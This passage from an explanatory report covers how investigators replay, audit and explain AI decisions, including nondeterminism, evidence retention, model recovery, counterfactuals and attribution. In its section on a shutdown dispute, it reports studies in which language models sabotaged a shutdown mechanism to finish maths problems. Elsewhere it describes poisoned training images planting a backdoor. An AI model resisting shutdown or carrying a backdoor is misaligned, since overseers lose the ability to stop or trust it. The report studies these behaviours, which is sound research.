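| Sampling settings | Some tokens become likelier and others less likely |
| Random seed | The program makes different random choices |
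| Software and hardware | Numbers round differently, which can change the text |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun give a similar list. They add model routing, the choice of which model or server handles a request.

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. The model learned its weights with one numbering, so a tokenizer that numbers the tokens differently would make its input meaningless. A small revision to the tokenizer, such as one that splits "€31,000" in a new place, is harder to notice.

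Tool responses go out of date even when nobody changes the system. Suppose the bank's language model queries a credit agency for the number of late payments an applicant has made in the past two years. In May the query returns two. By September one of those payments may be more than two years old, so the same query would return one. To repeat the May decision, the investigator has to give the model the recorded response instead of querying the agency again.

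An investigator needs both the sampling settings and the seed to repeat a sampled decision reliably. Suppose that, at temperature 1, a model deciding on a loan gives "refuse" a probability of 0.7 and "approve" 0.3. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "refuse" if the number is below 0.7. The seed determines the whole series of draws, so an investigator who has it can normally repeat them. Without the seed, about 30% of replays will approve the loan. If the investigator also uses the wrong temperature, say 0.5, approvals will fall to about 16%.

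The bank's original scoring model is much easier to replay. If version 3.2 is a logistic model with five inputs, the supplier needs to keep the five weights, the constant and the code that prepares the inputs, and the bank needs to keep its cut-off. The log already contains the applicant's data, and the model doesn't retrieve documents or make random choices. Two computers might produce scores that differ at around the sixteenth digit, but this could only affect someone who scored almost exactly 0.60. The preparation code is more likely to cause errors. If the old code converted yearly income to monthly income and the new code doesn't, income will count twelve times as much as it should.

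When the bank rents a language model through an API, the necessary records are split between two companies. The bank can keep its own prompt, documents, tool responses and temperature setting. The provider has the weights and the serving software, and may have added instructions the bank never saw. Even if both companies kept all of this, the output could depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

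### Why the same request gets different answers

Hosted models often give different texts for the same prompt even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains why, starting with rounding.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps only three. It adds 1230 and 4, gets 1234 and rounds this to 1230. Adding another 4 gives 1230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which it rounds to 1240. Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale. Thinking Machines Lab got 102 different totals by shuffling a list of eight numbers.

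A language model computes many long sums. A server collects requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together on the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU). A large batch has enough work to give every core complete sums of its own, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a single sum between several cores and then add their partial totals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The size of the batch depends on how many other customers are sending requests, so another customer's request can slightly change the numbers computed for the applicant's.

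The change is usually far too small to matter, except when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one run of a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run on the same question assigned "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Every later token depends on the text so far, so the two answers can differ more after the first difference.

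Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where they gave Feynman's place of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant code, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical.

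Batch-invariant code is slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the ordinary software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42, although the researchers had made little effort to optimise either.

Thinking Machines Lab disputes another explanation, given by many engineers and by Yuan and colleagues, that the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. When the lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last digit. It also says that language models rarely use operations whose result depends on which core finishes first when they generate text. The disagreement matters for record-keeping because no ordinary log could capture an order that depended on chance inside the chip. If the order depends on the batch instead, the server would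 give the same answer again to exactly the same set of requests. But an investigator would then need the requests of everyone who shared the batch with the applicant, which the provider could hardly hand over.

A replay that doesn't match the log is therefore weak evidence that someone altered the log or replaced the model. Replaying the application many times is more useful. If the model recommends refusal in 992 of 1,000 replays, rounding is unlikely to explain the refusal. If it recommends refusal in only 520, the original refusal may have resulted from rounding differences caused by other people's use of the service that morning.

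The investigator can also give the preserved model the logged answer one token at a time and compute how likely each token was, without generating new text. If the choice between two tokens was close, their probabilities will be nearly equal, even if a replay would have produced the other token.

### Numerical precision

How often texts diverge depends on how many digits the computer keeps. Yuan and colleagues compared three number formats. BF16, which is common because it saves memory, keeps 7 binary digits for the fractional part of a number. FP16 keeps 10 and FP32 keeps 23. The researchers ran four models at temperature 0 on maths and programming problems, using twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size.

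With BF16, over 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a set of maths problems diverged across the twelve combinations, compared with 2.2% with FP32. On a second set, from the AIME maths competition, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy was about 9 percentage points with BF16 and zero with FP32.

The 9-point figure is less alarming than it sounds because the AIME set has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the accuracy by more than 3 points. On the larger set, where most of the texts diverged, the standard deviation was only about 1 point. Many of the diverging texts probably still reached the same answer, although some answers may have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, leaving the accuracy about the same. An investigator may be able to recover the decision from a replay more reliably than the wording of the reasons. The models in these experiments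 had only 7 or 8 billion weights, and the researchers note that much larger ones might behave differently.

FP32 roughly doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but converts them to FP32 for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers diverged. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes an adjustment that uses fewer resources and makes outputs in different formats agree more often, but does not guarantee that they will be identical. A replay log should therefore include the number format as well as the model's name.

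### Deterministic modes

Companies that run their own models can now prevent much of this variation. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, has a batch-invariant mode that operators can turn on with a single setting. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the developers have tested the mode on models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families, among others, and on OpenAI's open-weight models. It works even when the model samples at random, provided the operator fixes the seed. The mode is still in beta and may slow the model down. It doesn't yet cover some calculations that vLLM spreads over several GPUs, though none of the tested models requires them.

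A similar program, SGLang, has had a deterministic mode since September 2025, when LMSYS announced it in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The mode builds on code from Thinking Machines Lab. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* also names varying batch sizes as the main source of nondeterminism.

These modes have to be on when the model makes the original decision. If the bank ran its model without the deterministic mode in May and turns it on in September, every replay will produce the same text, but that text may not match the log. The bank also needs to keep the old software and chips, or at least a record of them. Thinking Machines Lab says its batch-size example may give a different number on another GPU or software version.

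### Which evidence disappears first

Some of the records needed for a replay exist for less than a second. In ordinary digital forensics, investigators first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest, so they copy a computer's memory before its disks and leave archives until last. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order of volatility for AI systems.

| | Evidence | When an investigator can get it |
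| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Accelerator memory: activations and other working numbers on the GPU | Usually only if someone set up recording before the incident |
| 2 | The assembled context: everything the model received as text | If the serving software logged or intercepted it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | If someone was capturing them at the time |
| 4 | Host memory: the running state of the serving and agent programs | By copying the server's memory, though tools for reading the copy are immature |
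| 5 | Serving logs | If logging was on |
| 6 | The document store | At any time, but only as it stands on that day |
| 7 | Agent traces and agent memory | If the agent software saves them |
| 8 | Weights and checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) | Easily for the company that holds them |
| 9 | Training data and history | Usually only from the original developer |

The order matters in practice because a firm that copies its document store a week after an incident may preserve a corrected version of the document that caused the harm. If the firm logs the text that the search step passed to the model, it doesn't have to rely on that copy. For the fourth layer, *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) describes copying a personal computer's memory during conversations with language models running on it, because prompts and temporary settings often never reach the disk.

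Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that the people an incident affects first often can't get the evidence most likely to explain it. In their example of the fraudulent product, the financial firm notices the harm, but the model's supplier holds any proof of a poisoned fine-tuning set, which is in the ninth layer. Training data is durable, so the supplier doesn't have to act quickly, but the firm may already have lost the short-lived evidence that only it could have saved.

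I find this pattern more convincing than the exact ranking. The ranking treats weights as stable, but companies can choose to discard them, and some models keep learning after deployment, so their weights can change within minutes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated on a collection of real investigations. *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics, notes that researchers have also not yet evaluated whether the tools investigators would use to explain models' outputs produce useful forensic evidence.

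### Proving which model ran

Even complete records do not establish that the preserved model is the one that made the decision. In the fraudulent-product example, the regulator has transcripts and a reported version number, then learns that the supplier has updated the model. The supplier could offer to run the old version, but the regulator would have to take its word that this was the version that produced the transcripts.

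Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed output and the model version, configuration, retrieved material and serving conditions that produced it. They call this missing record "model-version attestation".

Part of this is already routine for computer files. A program can calculate a hash, a short code that depends on every digit in a file. If someone changes a single weight, the hash will almost certainly change too. The supplier could log the hash of the weights with each decision and sign the entry so that any alteration could be detected. When the supplier later produced a file of weights, the regulator could calculate its hash and compare it with the logged one.

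The comparison would show that the file matches the log entry, but a careless or dishonest supplier could have logged the hash of one model while running another. To rule this out, the regulator needs evidence from the machine itself. Stoica and colleagues describe remote attestation, in which a protected area of a chip lets an outsider verify the code running inside it. For a large language model, attestation would also have to cover the weights, the prompt and many GPUs. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the AI Act's logging rules point towards the need for such a record but do not define one.

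### Retired models

Providers regularly withdraw old models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company notified developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which gave customers two months to finish any replays.

The main reason for retiring models is cost. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, Anthropic says its operating costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers. It also acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for ongoing and comparative studies.

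In 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. This makes a replay possible in principle. However, the company only hopes to make past models publicly available again, so an outside investigator would need its cooperation. Claude Opus 3 is an exception, having stayed accessible after Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026, but The Decoder reports that there is no similar commitment for later models.

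Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights also lasts only as long as the company does. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomes the promise but suggests that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closed. This would matter for long disputes, which can outlast a technology company.

A full snapshot must include the software that runs the model as well as the weights. One of Anthropic's three faults in 2025 came from a compiler that sometimes caused the wrong tokens to be chosen. Running the same weights on the repaired software would not reproduce those answers. An investigator might then conclude that the customer's log was wrong, when the provider had fixed the fault.

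### Recovering a model from memory

If nobody kept a copy, an investigator may still be able to recover the model from a machine that is running it. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for this. The main example is a self-driving car that keeps learning on the road and then misreads a traffic sign. The manufacturer's original model is of limited use, because the car's weights have changed since it left the factory.

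The tool takes copies of the computer's main memory and the GPU's memory. It finds the objects that describe the network's layers, follows their links to the weights, and rebuilds the network on the investigator's own machine. In tests, it recovered all 30 models, the largest with about 94 million weights, and each rebuilt model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. Recovery took between about one minute and six hours.

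They also showed how much the timing of a snapshot can matter. They kept training two image classifiers, copied the memory every five minutes, and partway through added poisoned images intended to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model misread a sign. In the smaller classifier, the pattern almost never worked in one snapshot but worked about 98% of the time in the next, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. An investigator with only the earlier snapshot would not have found the backdoor.

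The method requires someone to copy the complete memory while the model is still loaded, and protected areas of memory can prevent this. It suits a car or a drone in the investigator's possession much better than a hosted service, whose servers a customer can't reach.

Recovered weights may also be useless without the program that applies them. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier recovery methods, including *AI Psychiatry*, failed on models with customised code. The paper's new tool, Zen, recovers that code too. It then compares the unknown model with a library of well-known open models, picks the closest one and adds the missing parts. Zen identified the correct base for all 21 models tested, including versions of the language model Llama 3.

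In a demonstration with a drone's vision system, Zen linked 342 of the 59,054 functions (separate pieces of program code) in the computer's memory to the model. It identified the model as a modified version of YoloV5, a public image-recognition network, and got it running again. This let the researchers test it with images altered to mislead it, and 82.3% of these attacks succeeded.

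## What does re-running the model with changed inputs reveal?

An investigator with a preserved model can run cases that are missing from the log. She first replays a logged input unchanged to check that the model produces the logged output. Then she changes one factor, holds everything else fixed and runs the model again. If the output changes, that factor affected the output.

Stoica and colleagues suggest re-running the model with changed inputs when a video security system raises a false alarm. An engineer could mask parts of the recording until the alarm signal weakens, and so find the part of the picture that set it off.

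Replay also settles the question of the two loan rules. Four rules fitted the bank's records, which included nobody with only a high income or only a favoured postcode. The investigator can now type in both missing kinds of applicant:

| Rule | High income, other postcode | Low income, favoured postcode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income decides | Approved | Refused |
| Postcode decides | Refused | Approved |
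| Applicant needs both | Refused | Refused |
| Applicant needs at least one | Approved | Approved |

Each rule predicts a different pair of answers, so two runs are enough to identify which rule the model uses. If the model approves the first applicant and refuses the second, it uses the income rule.

For a model with ten yes/no features, a computer could run every missing input almost at once. With many more features, the investigator has to choose the inputs that bear on her question. For the refused applicant, a handful may do. Suppose version 3.2 is the simple logistic model, with a cut-off at 0.60:

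| Change to the applicant's data | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.54 | Refused |
| One late payment instead of two | 0.59 | Refused |
| Three years in her job instead of 14 months | 0.56 | Refused |
| No late payments | 0.63 | Approved |
| One late payment and three years in her job | 0.61 | Approved |

Changing both late payments together reverses the decision, as the last row shows. Someone who tried only the separate changes in the second and third rows would have concluded that neither factor mattered. Testing combinations soon takes many runs, since ten factors already allow 1,023 of them.

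Replay avoids the confounding that an unlogged input, such as the credit agency's fraud warning, can cause. The model used the warning, so the investigator has to supply a value for it when she re-runs the model. If she keeps that value fixed and deletes the late payments, the decision stays the same.

### When the model samples

When a language model samples at random, one changed run proves little. The investigator has to compare how often the model refuses:

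effect = P(refusal with the original prompt) − P(refusal with the changed prompt)

Suppose the bank's system prompt contains the sentence "Be cautious with applicants who changed jobs recently." The investigator runs the refused applicant's file 100 times with the original prompt and gets 30 refusals. She deletes the sentence, runs the file another 100 times and gets 3. She estimates that the sentence raises this applicant's probability of refusal by 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27.

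Another 200 runs would give slightly different numbers. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 100) ≈ 0.049

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.17 to 0.37. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the whole difference. If she ran each prompt 1,000 times and got the same proportions, the interval would be narrower, from 0.24 to 0.30.

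Detecting rare behaviour takes many more runs. If the model does something once in 1,000 runs, an investigator who tries 100 has a 90% chance of never seeing it. Testing many changes can also produce false positives. If she tests 20 sentences that have no effect, on average one of the 95% confidence intervals will exclude zero by chance.

Deleting a sentence removes its meaning from the prompt, but it also makes the prompt shorter and may leave the next sentence without context. The investigator could check whether these other changes affect the output by replacing the sentence with a harmless one of about the same length.

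### A dispute about shutdown

In 2025, researchers changed a model's prompts to investigate its apparent motives. Palisade Research had given language models a series of maths problems in a simulated computer environment. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. The sabotage could have reflected a drive to survive, but the models had also received conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown.

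Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes its investigation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. The team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions:

| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may appear and that the model must comply | 84% |
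| Clarified instructions: complying takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Clarified instructions, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has finished the problems | 100% |

A strong drive to survive should have caused some resistance in the last two versions, but there was none. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs of each.

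Gemini's chains of thought had already suggested that the instructions were confusing. In them, it speculated that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the runs where it didn't comply with the original instructions, and in 89% of the noncompliant runs with the advance warning. A chain of thought can omit or misstate what influenced a model, so changing the prompts gives better evidence than reading the chains of thought alone.

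The researchers counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure, including looking through the files or submitting answers early, so the 7% figure doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The clarified instructions set the priority, but they also told the model to keep requesting problems, because in some runs it had treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. The table therefore can't show how much of the rise from 84% to 100% came from the priority alone. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

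Palisade's results were less clear-cut. Its paper *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but didn't eliminate it. When Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than the team's own prompts. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Resistance again depended on the wording, and the models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt.

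One reader of the Google DeepMind study objected that a model might recognise that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. If so, clearer instructions would outweigh this reasoning, but wouldn't show that it was absent. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing between avoiding shutdown to finish a user's task and seeking to survive regardless of the task. The experiments are good evidence that trying to finish the task is enough to explain what happened in this environment. They can't rule out a weak tendency to seek survival regardless of the task, and the researchers don't claim that they do.

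### What would have happened in one past run?

An effect of 0.27 describes a tendency of the model. The applicant wants to know whether, in the one run where the model refused her, it would have approved her if the bank had left out the sentence about recent job changes.

Sometimes we can nearly tell from the frequencies whether a refusal depended on the sentence. Of all the possible sets of random draws the program could make, 30% lead to a refusal with the sentence and only 3% without it. At most 3% therefore lead to a refusal either way, which leaves at least 27% that do so only when the sentence is there. So, leaving aside the uncertainty in the estimates, at least 27 out of 30 refusals, or 90%, depended on the sentence.

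This reasoning is less helpful when the effect is smaller. If the model refuses in 70% of runs with the sentence and 50% without it, somewhere between 29% and 71% of the refusals with the sentence depended on it. More runs would not narrow this range. To narrow it, the investigator would need to know the random draws in the applicant's run and how the program would have used them with a different prompt.

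Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, treat this as the difference between an intervention and a counterfactual. An intervention changes the system and produces new, unrelated samples. A counterfactual changes the system but keeps the chance events that produced one particular output. To separate chance from the rest of the computation, they describe the choice of a token as

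token chosen = the token with the largest value of (logit + Gumbel noise)

The logit is the number the model computes for a token before softmax converts it to a probability. The noise is a random number drawn separately for each token from a Gumbel distribution. With this distribution, the probability that a token has the highest total of logit plus noise is exactly its softmax probability.

In two invented runs, the model must write "refuse" or "approve". With the original prompt, the probability is 0.7 for "refuse" (logit −0.36) and 0.3 for "approve" (logit −1.20). Without the sentence, both probabilities are 0.5 (logit −0.69).

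| | Noise (refuse, approve) | Totals with the sentence | Totals without the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First run | 0.2, 0.9 | −0.16, −0.30: refuse | −0.49, 0.21: approve |
| Second run | 1.0, 0.1 | 0.64, −1.10: refuse | 0.31, −0.59: refuse |

The log would show the same prompt and the same refusal for both runs, but only the first refusal depended on the sentence.

The simplest solution is to save the noise. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea, and ask how the answer would have continued if the model had written "purple". They save the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes little memory and lets the program recreate the noise for the whole vocabulary later. Restarting the model after the new word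 with the original seed isn't enough, because the run now starts from a longer input and the random draws no longer line up with the same tokens.

If nobody saved the noise, an algorithm by Ravfogel and colleagues can estimate it. The algorithm randomly draws noise values from those that would have produced the logged text, then reuses them with the changed model. Each set of values gives one possible counterfactual, so the investigator gets a range of answers with probabilities.

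They tried this after editing a small language model, GPT2-XL, to place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had put the museum in Paris and generated a counterfactual version of each. Only 54.6% of the new versions mentioned Rome, and unrelated details often changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108, and its founder became a pope.

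Both methods assume a particular sampling mechanism, and no number of test runs can confirm that assumption. As Ravfogel and colleagues explain, two mechanisms can produce identical frequencies under every intervention but different counterfactuals. If the probability of refusal is 0.7 with the sentence and 0.5 without it, Gumbel noise implies that 29% of the refusals depended on the sentence, while another mechanism with the same frequencies could give 71%. If the bank's software used Gumbel noise and saved it, the mechanism is known. Otherwise, the investigator has to choose one.

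Chatzi and colleagues prefer Gumbel noise because it keeps the original token unless another token has become more likely relative to it. If a model chose A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4, it will still choose A after a change that raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that such counterfactuals always make the observed token more likely than it would be in a fresh run. This is reasonable when the token is the decision itself, but harder to justify when the surrounding sentence has changed and the same word would now mean something else.

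### Explanations for the person affected

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose telling people how their data would have to differ for them to get another result. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them they would have got it if they had earned £45,000.

More formally, a counterfactual explanation is a statement that a system returned a score p because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned p′ if those values had been different and all the others had stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues want such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it or find out what to change. To produce one, the lender needs to run its model but doesn't have to reveal or interpret the weights.

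A decision usually has several such explanations. The bank could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with no late payments, or with one late payment and three years in her job. Wachter and colleagues suggest looking for the smallest change that produces the desired result, but they acknowledge that philosophers haven't agreed on how to measure the distance between possible worlds. For example, it isn't clear whether one late payment is a bigger change than two years in a job. Wachter and colleagues think several varied explanations will often be more useful than the single closest one.

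The choice also lets the bank be selective. Suppose its model approves anyone who has either a high income or a favoured postcode. The bank could truthfully tell an applicant with neither that a higher income would have got her the loan, without mentioning that a favoured postcode would have too.

Some explanations describe a change that nobody could make without also changing something else. By the time the applicant has spent three years in her job, her two late payments will be more than two years old and will no longer count. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest changing related variables together, such as income and career. An investigator's test inputs can also combine values that don't occur together in real life. The model will return a score for an 18-year-old who has spent ten years in her current job, but that score may reveal little about how the model treats real applicants.

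### What attribution scores leave out

Feature attribution takes a different approach and gives every input a number for its share of the result. The Shapley value, on which the popular method SHAP relies, comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among players. For a loan, one starts with a baseline applicant and switches her features one by one to those of the real applicant, noting how much each switch changes the score. Because the changes can depend on the order, the Shapley value averages them over every possible order:

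φⱼ = average over all orders of [score just after switching feature j − score just before]

The averages always add up to the difference between the real applicant's score and the baseline's. This makes them look like a full account of the decision, but very different rules can produce the same averages. Take an applicant with a high income and a favoured postcode, a baseline applicant with neither, and a score of 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

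| | Applicant needs both | Applicant needs at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch income first | Income 0, postcode 1 | Income 1, postcode 0 |
| Switch postcode first | Income 1, postcode 0 | Income 0, postcode 1 |
| Shapley values | Income 0.5, postcode 0.5 | Income 0.5, postcode 0.5 |
| Decision without the favoured postcode | Refused | Approved |

Someone who sees only the two values of 0.5 can't tell whether the applicant would have got the loan with a different postcode, but re-running the model once with that postcode would show this.

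Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference from the baseline. It is linear in their sense if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

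Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a user can work out from the attributions how the model would respond if one input changed. They judge each procedure for doing so by its success on the model where it does worst. If the possible models are varied enough, as neural networks usually are, no procedure can guarantee better results than random guessing. A positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the input will raise the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the input has no effect. They mention researchers who treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain entry criteria for clinical trials had no effect on patients' survival.

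This is because forcing the numbers to add up doesn't help answer a what-if question, and because the numbers depend on how the model treats baseline cases that may be nothing like the applicant.

The worst case might be rare in practice, so the theorem alone doesn't make SHAP useless for a typical bank's model. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in a mathematical analysis of simpler models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Linear models are an exception, because most attribution methods describe them correctly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring the whole group instead, so in the loan example, income and postcode might share one score.

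Different attribution methods can also disagree about the same decision. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% said they had encountered this in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes that practitioners have little evidence about which method to trust, and proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. That might reduce confusion, but methods that agree can still be wrong.

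Karimi blames such disputes on a failure to look for the true causal model, which he thinks would provide the missing standard of correctness. But an investigator who asks how a preserved model responds to its inputs already has a standard, because they can change the input and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly advise users to define the question precisely and then evaluate the model repeatedly, which can work better than many complicated attribution methods.

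### Checking a company's explanation

An applicant who can't run the model has to rely on what the company tells her. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare her to a clubgoer at a nightclub door. The bouncer turns the clubgoer away because of their skin colour but says it is because of their white shoes. The clubgoer can confirm that they are wearing white shoes and were refused entry, but not that the bouncer refuses everyone in white shoes.

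A company could automate this kind of lie. It would make the decision with a model that uses a forbidden feature, such as nationality, then find a second model that ignores nationality but gives the same answer for this applicant, and present the second model to her as the explanation. Such models are easy to find, because half of all possible yes/no rules that ignore nationality agree with any given decision. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that nobody can detect the deception from a single explanation. They don't show that any lender does this, though they cite others' findings that Facebook's explanations of its advertisements were incomplete and could be misleading.

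A campaign group can expose the bouncer by sending two people who differ only in skin colour. Similarly, an auditor can submit two loan applications that are identical except for the forbidden feature. If the decisions differ, no explanation based only on the permitted features can be correct. If the model samples its decisions, the auditor would have to submit both applications many times and compare how often each is approved.

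Le Merrer and Trédan tested how hard it is to find such a pair. They trained 30 small neural networks on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers and treated four features as forbidden: employment, age, foreign nationality, and sex and marital status combined. Replacing customers' values for all four features with those of other real customers changed 4.25% of the decisions, while replacing only sex and marital status changed 0.27%.

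They calculate that a user would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding a changed decision. These figures seem too high. If each pair has a probability p of exposing the model, the chance that n pairs all fail to expose it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 1% gives about 106 and 1,700 pairs, whereas their figures correspond to 99.9% confidence.

A regulator with a copy of the model could easily run either number of queries, but an applicant with only one identity has no realistic way to do so. A live service may also limit the number of requests outsiders can make. Le Merrer and Trédan found more changed decisions, about 8%, when they gave one forbidden feature a random value, but the resulting profiles looked artificial, and a dishonest company might recognise them as tests. If no tested pair shows that the model uses the forbidden feature, the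 model may still use it in untested cases.

Le Merrer and Trédan think these difficulties undermine remote explanation altogether. The difficulties could equally support letting auditors run their own queries, which Cen and Alur consider the minimum for a meaningful audit. One of their reasons is that an auditor can attribute the results to the system itself, whereas evidence from other forms of access is less conclusive. The company also doesn't have to hand over its code or training data, and an auditor can repeat the same tests after the company changes the model.

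Querying a model can't show what its developers intended or whether they followed good practice. To explain a past decision, an auditor needs to query the version of the model that made it.

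## What do internal states show that inputs and outputs do not?

Querying a preserved model shows how its output depends on its input. An investigator may also want to know how the model got from one to the other. For example, the bank's language model may have inferred the applicant's sex from her covering note, and this may have affected the refusal. The investigator can look for evidence of this in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output.

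For every token, a language model has a list of these numbers, called a vector, at each layer. In a large model, a vector might contain 8,192 numbers. Each layer computes results from the vectors and adds them to the vectors, and the last layer's vector determines the probabilities for the next token.

The numbers in a model's internal state have no labels, and most of them play a part in several unrelated concepts. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), concepts probably share numbers in this way because models represent more concepts than they have neurons (individual units that each produce one number). A concept such as "late payment" therefore usually corresponds to a pattern across many numbers.

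### Reading a property with a probe

A probe is a small model that predicts some property from an activation vector. To build one for the applicant's sex, the investigator could run the preserved model on 2,000 applications from people whose sex she knows. She would save the vector h from one layer, just before the model writes its recommendation, and fit a logistic formula to half of the applications:

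probability that the applicant is a woman = σ(u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + c)

The u's are the probe's weights and c is a constant. If the probe is correct for 95% of the other half, one can work out an applicant's sex from the activations, even if no application states it.

The model might still not use this information. The probe could also be detecting something correlated with sex in these applications, such as occupation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore treat probing as a forensic indicator, not automatic proof of cause. They add that such techniques are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce.

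### Testing a cause with patching

Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the output. The investigator runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other and lets the computation continue. If the output changes, the copied activation caused the change.

Suppose that the bank's scoring model is a small neural network with two intermediate numbers. The first, h₁, rises with late payments, and h₂ rises only if an applicant has both late payments and large debts. With the refused applicant's other data, the formula is

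score = σ(0.53 − 0.07h₁ − 0.30h₂)

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two late payments | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | Refused |
| No late payments | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | Approved |
| Two late payments, with h₁ from the second run | 0 | 1 | 0.56 | Refused |
| Two late payments, with h₂ from the second run | 1 | 0 | 0.61 | Approved |

The first two rows show that the late payments led to the refusal. The last two show that this happened mainly through h₂, in combination with the applicant's debts. Because the model is so small, the investigator could also have learned this by varying the debts as well as the late payments. A language model's input can vary in far too many ways to test them all, and the step the investigator cares about may be something the model inferred rather than something stated in the input.

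Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied an intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation. When given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". Its activations included patterns for Texas, which neither the prompt nor the answer mentions. When the researchers suppressed these patterns and activated the ones for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used the state as an intermediate step, although the researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

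Some replacements that weren't American states worked only when the researchers made the new pattern unusually strong. This is a reason for caution, because a very strong pattern can put the model into a state that no real input would produce.

### Tracing a path with an attribution graph

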